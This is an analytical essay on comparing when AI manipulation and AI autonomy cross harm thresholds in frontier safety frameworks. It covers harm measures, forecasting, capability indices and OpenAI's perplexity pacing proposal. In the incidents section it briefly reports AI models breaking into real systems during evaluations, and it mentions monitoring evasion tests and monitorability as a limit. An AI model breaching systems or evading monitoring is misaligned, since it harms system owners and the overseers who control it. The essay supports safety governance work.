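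Google also doesn't say whether it estimates the "additional expected harm at severe scale" in its manipulation and weapons CCLs before or after allowing for society's response. If it allows for the response, the estimate already includes the benefit of slowness and social defences, and Google shouldn't use them again as reasons for lighter security. If it doesn't, two models could reach their thresholds with the same expected harm and still do very different amounts of damage, because society would limit one harm more than the other.

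## Can a shared measure of harm show which capability arrives first?

In principle, a shared measure of harm can show which capability arrives first. A shift in opinion and a time horizon have no common unit, but each capability adds some expected harm, which changes as models improve. Someone who wants to compare the two can choose a level of harm, S, work out when each capability's added harm first reaches it, and compare the dates.

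Let H_m(t) be the expected harm per year that AI manipulation adds at time t, compared with some baseline, and let H_a(t) be the same quantity for autonomy. The crossing dates are:

T_m(S) = the earliest t at which H_m(t) ≥ S

T_a(S) = the earliest t at which H_a(t) ≥ S

Manipulation arrives first if T_m(S) is earlier than T_a(S). The argument also covers AI research automation, which does most of its harm by increasing other dangers, because H_a can be the total increase in those dangers.

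To show which crossing date comes first, the tests only need to rank models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the available scales of AI ability do this but don't measure the gaps between models. Unlike a degree on a thermometer, one point on a benchmark may represent a tiny improvement or a huge one. That undermines many claims about how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't affect the order of crossing dates. If the harm reaches S when a model scores 70, the crossing date is the day a model first scores 70, even if the points on the scale represent unequal improvements.

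### What the comparison requires

The two dates are comparable only if the calculations behind them meet four conditions:

- They use one S, in one unit and over one period. Fifty deaths a year isn't the same as fifty deaths in a single incident, and a stolen election needs a conversion into deaths or dollars.
- They use one baseline, such as a world without generative AI.
- They make the same assumptions about who can use the models and which safeguards are in place.
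- They include a usable conversion from each test score to an amount of harm.

Current frameworks don't meet the first two conditions, since their figures for serious harm range from 50 deaths to thousands and their baselines differ from one threshold to the next. Developers could fix both problems by agreeing on a common figure and a common baseline.

Converting a test score into an estimate of harm is harder. Lewis describes two steps between a score and the ability people care about. The score has to reflect the trait the test is meant to measure, and that trait has to correspond to the ability. A stopwatch measures a football player's running speed very well, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Estimating harm adds a third step, from a model's ability to the damage it does.

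### An invented example

Suppose that expected harm is proportional to capability, and that capability doubles every 12 months for manipulation and every 4 months for autonomy. Manipulation adds 50 expected deaths a year by year 1, and autonomy adds 50 by year 2. All these numbers are invented. With t in years, they give two curves:

H_m(t) = 25 × 2^t

H_a(t) = 0.78 × 8^t

Raising S from 50 to 1,000, a factor of 20, requires about 4.3 more doublings. These take 4.3 years for manipulation but only 1.4 years for autonomy.

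| S (expected deaths a year) | Manipulation crosses (year) | Autonomy crosses (year) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 141 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

The order reverses at about 141 deaths a year, although the models are the same in every row. The capability with the head start reaches a low S first, while the one that grows faster reaches a high S first. Which capability arrives first therefore depends on the chosen S. In this example, a threshold near California's 50 deaths would give the opposite answer to one near OpenAI's thousands.

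Manipulation's one-year lead also depends on the baseline, and would almost disappear if the developer counted only the harm added since the previous year's models. Manipulation's figure doubles every year, so this change would halve it, and it would cross 50 deaths in year 2 instead of year 1. Autonomy's figure grows eightfold each year, so it would fall by only an eighth and cross about three weeks later.

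Safeguards can have an even larger effect. If they prevented 90% of the harm from manipulation, the remaining harm would reach 50 deaths 3.3 years later, well after autonomy does. If a developer assumed strong safeguards for one capability and none for the other, the order it found would mostly reflect that assumption.

The result also depends on the assumed growth rates. The four-month doubling time assumed for autonomy is close to the faster estimate for METR's time horizons, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. If autonomy doubled at that slower rate, the order would reverse at 400 deaths instead of 141. At 1,000 deaths, autonomy's lead would shrink from almost two years to about five months.

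The most doubtful assumption is that harm is proportional to capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests instead that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady improvement in a model looks like exponential growth in its time horizon.

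If harm followed that steady improvement instead, and autonomy added 25 more deaths each year, autonomy would still reach 50 deaths in year 2 but wouldn't reach 1,000 until year 40. Manipulation would reach both levels first.

Harm might not increase smoothly with capability. A model that fails at one step of replication may do almost no damage, while a successor that completes that step may do a great deal. A persuasive model can change the result of a close election but not of a lopsided one.

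### How errors in harm become errors in dates

If the true harm is twice the estimate, the capability crossed S one doubling earlier than the developer thought. If it is four times the estimate, the capability crossed two doublings earlier. In general:

uncertainty in the date = doubling time × log2(uncertainty factor)

If the highest plausible estimate of harm is 100 times the lowest, the estimates span about 6.6 doublings. That makes the crossing date uncertain by 6.6 years for manipulation and 2.2 years for autonomy. The range is wider for manipulation because that capability grows more slowly.

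A factor of 100 is plausible. In the earlier example of a stolen election, expected deaths ranged from 100 to 5,000 depending only on the assumed effect on the chance of war.

With the best estimate in the middle of each range and S at 1,000, manipulation crosses the threshold between year 2.0 and year 8.6. Autonomy crosses between year 2.3 and year 4.5, so its whole range lies inside manipulation's. Even so, autonomy has about an 85% chance of arriving first if each range has a 95% chance of containing the true date and the errors are independent and normally distributed. At S = 50, manipulation has about a 71% chance of arriving first.

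An error common to both estimates can change which capability crosses the threshold first. For example, a developer might overestimate how many people want to misuse AI, which would inflate both estimates. If both are ten times too high, correcting them has the same effect on the dates as raising S tenfold. With S at 50, manipulation would cross at year 4.3 instead of year 1, and autonomy at year 3.1 instead of year 2, so autonomy would cross first. The order might stay the same at other values of S, but it is certain to hold for a shared error of any size only if both harms grow at the same rate.

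### Harm that needs both capabilities

Some crimes need both manipulation and autonomy, though the argument treats them as separate sources of harm. OpenAI includes social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy because an AI agent may have to trick an employee into giving up a password before it can continue an attack by itself.

Suppose models add 30 expected deaths a year through manipulation alone, 30 through autonomy alone and 40 through schemes that need both, and the threshold S is 50. If the developer counts the 40 as manipulation, only manipulation has crossed the threshold. If it counts them as autonomy, only autonomy has. If it leaves them out of both totals, neither has.

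A consistent rule would count, for each capability, the harm that would be prevented if the models lost it. Removing either capability would prevent the 40 deaths that depend on both, so the figure for each is 70 deaths and both have crossed the threshold. If most of the harm comes from schemes that need both capabilities, they will cross the threshold at close to the same time, and the order will mean little.

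OpenAI's rule for autonomous replication differs by excluding any harm that relies on capabilities in its Tracked Categories. Persuasion is no longer a Tracked Category, so a model that supports its copies through skilful fraud can count as replicating. If OpenAI began tracking persuasion again, some of that fraud might no longer count, and replication would seem to arrive later even though no model had changed.

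If a form of autonomy requires a certain skill at deception, models can't acquire that form of autonomy before they have the skill. But this doesn't show that models will reach a manipulation threshold first, because fooling a help desk takes much less skill than swaying an electorate.

### Crossings that nobody records

A developer can't report that a model has crossed a threshold that doesn't exist. This problem affected a forecasting survey in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the answers of 421 people surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. At the time, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium for persuasion and Low for autonomy.

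The forecasting site Metaculus ran a matching question on whether OpenAI would report a model at Medium or higher for autonomy. It resolved as yes, which fits the rating OpenAI gave o3-mini in January. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would report High persuasion. But OpenAI dropped the category in April, so it could not give a High rating for the rest of the year, however persuasive its models became.

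In OpenAI's ratings, autonomy rose in 2025 while persuasion stayed the same. This difference reflects OpenAI's framework as much as its models. The same problem now affects replication, because no developer has a binding threshold for it in its main framework.

Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps by applying one company's definition to another's models, for instance by running Google's manipulation experiment on an OpenAI model. They would still have to estimate the harm themselves. If they could test only released models, they would also date the threshold crossing too late whenever a company had used a model internally for months before release.

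### Findings that date caution

Developers sometimes announce that they can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI did so in August for Astra's cyberattack skills and confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, in September. It had taken the same approach to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

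Neither announcement about Astra says when the model acquired the ability. They show only that OpenAI became worried enough to act in August and had enough evidence to be fairly confident in September. Astra might have had the ability before anyone tested for it.

A gap of 25 days hardly matters, but the gap could be much longer for a harm that developers can't test directly. Suppose a developer in the invented example, with S at 1,000, says it can't rule out a crossing once the top of its range for harm reaches S. It would say this about manipulation in year 2.0 and about autonomy in year 2.3, even though its best estimates put autonomy's crossing almost two years before manipulation's. The cautious finding about manipulation comes first only because the developer knows less about how quickly manipulation will arrive.

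Readers can reasonably compare such findings only if the developer uses the same burden of proof for both capabilities. Even then, the findings show when the developer should start preparing for each capability, not which is likely to arrive first. Anthropic's November finding about AI research is harder still to compare because the company based it on the progress it expected from future models. A developer could avoid much of this confusion by publishing, for each threshold, the date when it could no longer rule out a crossing and the date when it judged a crossing more likely than not.

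### Asking forecasters

Developers could also ask people to forecast when AI will cross each threshold. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The participants estimated how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. METR wanted to learn how to interpret evaluation results, because people who agree on a measurement of AI research ability often disagree about what would follow from it.

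This design is promising because it asks forecasters for the missing estimate of what consequences a capability would have. A similar survey on manipulation could ask forecasters how much fraud or political violence would follow if experiments found that models shifted opinions by a given amount. If both surveys specified the same S, baseline and safeguards, the resulting dates would be comparable.

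The forecasts would still depend on the forecasters' understanding, and recent experience is not encouraging. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic, however, imply that AI was already speeding up the company's research by about 1.6 times. It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 had forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

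A survey organiser can at least ask about deaths or financial losses from AI-run fraud instead of a company's rating. The question would mean the same thing after a company changed its framework, although somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

### Waiting for incidents

Real incidents are evidence of a capability that doesn't have to be converted from a test score. If a model breaks into a company's systems, models had that capability by the date of the break-in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

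These incidents caused nothing like severe harm, so they don't establish when S was crossed, but they do show that models had some of the abilities involved. Such incidents can also change what developers do. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, partly in response to the break-in.

A count of incidents would probably make autonomy seem to arrive first. A break-in leaves records on a server, and investigators can often trace it to a particular model. A voter who changed sides after talking to a chatbot may not know anyone tried to manipulate them, and may have had other reasons for switching. Manipulation could do a lot of damage before anyone identified a clear case.

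Waiting for severe incidents would remove most of the doubt about how large the harm is, but by then it would have happened. Incidents are therefore more useful as a check on forecasts. If a developer's estimate implied a hundred small AI-run frauds a year and investigators found none, the developer would have to explain whether it had overestimated the harm or the investigators had missed the frauds.

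### What a capability index can order

Some researchers avoid harm altogether and measure how capable a model is in general. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining benchmarks. Lewis gives its formula, in which a model's expected score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number α for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

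If α is 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model at that difficulty 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks.

The index can rank models, including models that never took the same tests. But it gives each model only one number, so it can't show whether a model is closer to dangerous manipulation or to dangerous autonomy. A researcher would first have to estimate the index value at which each danger reaches S, which requires the same conversion from capability to harm as before. If those values were, hypothetically, 170 for manipulation and 180 for autonomy, dangerous manipulation would arrive first.

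It also requires each danger to closely track the index. That is doubtful for manipulation, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model specifically to persuade had more effect than making it larger. The index probably tracks AI research ability better. According to Lewis, most benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are skills an AI researcher needs.

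That change in the benchmarks may also have affected the measured pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Lewis suggests that steady progress could look like acceleration because the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones and suit reasoning models particularly well. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. If this explanation is right, the index and METR's time horizons could share the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker support for a real acceleration than it seems.

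### Perplexity as a common scale

OpenAI's proposal from November 2026 uses a single measurement. Log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, is low when a model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct piece of text. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

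Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones. Developers could therefore use perplexity to tell that a new ability is likely, but not whether it would be manipulation, autonomy or something else. OpenAI's published figures also measure how well its models predict its own code, and that skill is presumably more relevant to AI research than to changing a voter's mind.

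A larger omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far better at long tasks in those years, mainly through reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. A crossing date based on perplexity would not have reflected most of that increase in autonomy.

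Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. ITHome's Chinese news report on the paper, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The index scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

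| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Two general scales can rank the same models differently, even before anyone tries to relate them to a particular harm. GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four models by loss, but only third by the index. A limit based on loss would have stopped it before o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

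Companies also measure perplexity on different texts and divide the text into pieces differently. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's models because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. According to Mowshowitz, MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Most developers can't yet make such a comparison.

A company could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think that further training may already be enough to turn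 an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which a limit on perplexity wouldn't prevent.

They still support the proposal, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. That is a sensible argument for limiting the pace of development, since a limit can be useful even if it is based on only part of what makes a model dangerous. But perplexity is still no better at showing which of two dangers will arrive first.

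OpenAI proposes the perplexity scale as a way to pace development, not to rank dangers. A News reports that on 30 November the company said the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. People Matters quotes OpenAI describing perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date.

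Kaplan would use several measures instead of one. ITHome lists benchmarks of fully trained models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work within the companies. Kaplan also suggests waiting a while before using a new model internally to build its successor. These measures would give much better warning of dangerous autonomy than perplexity alone. None of the measures ITHome lists directly tests how well a model can manipulate the public.
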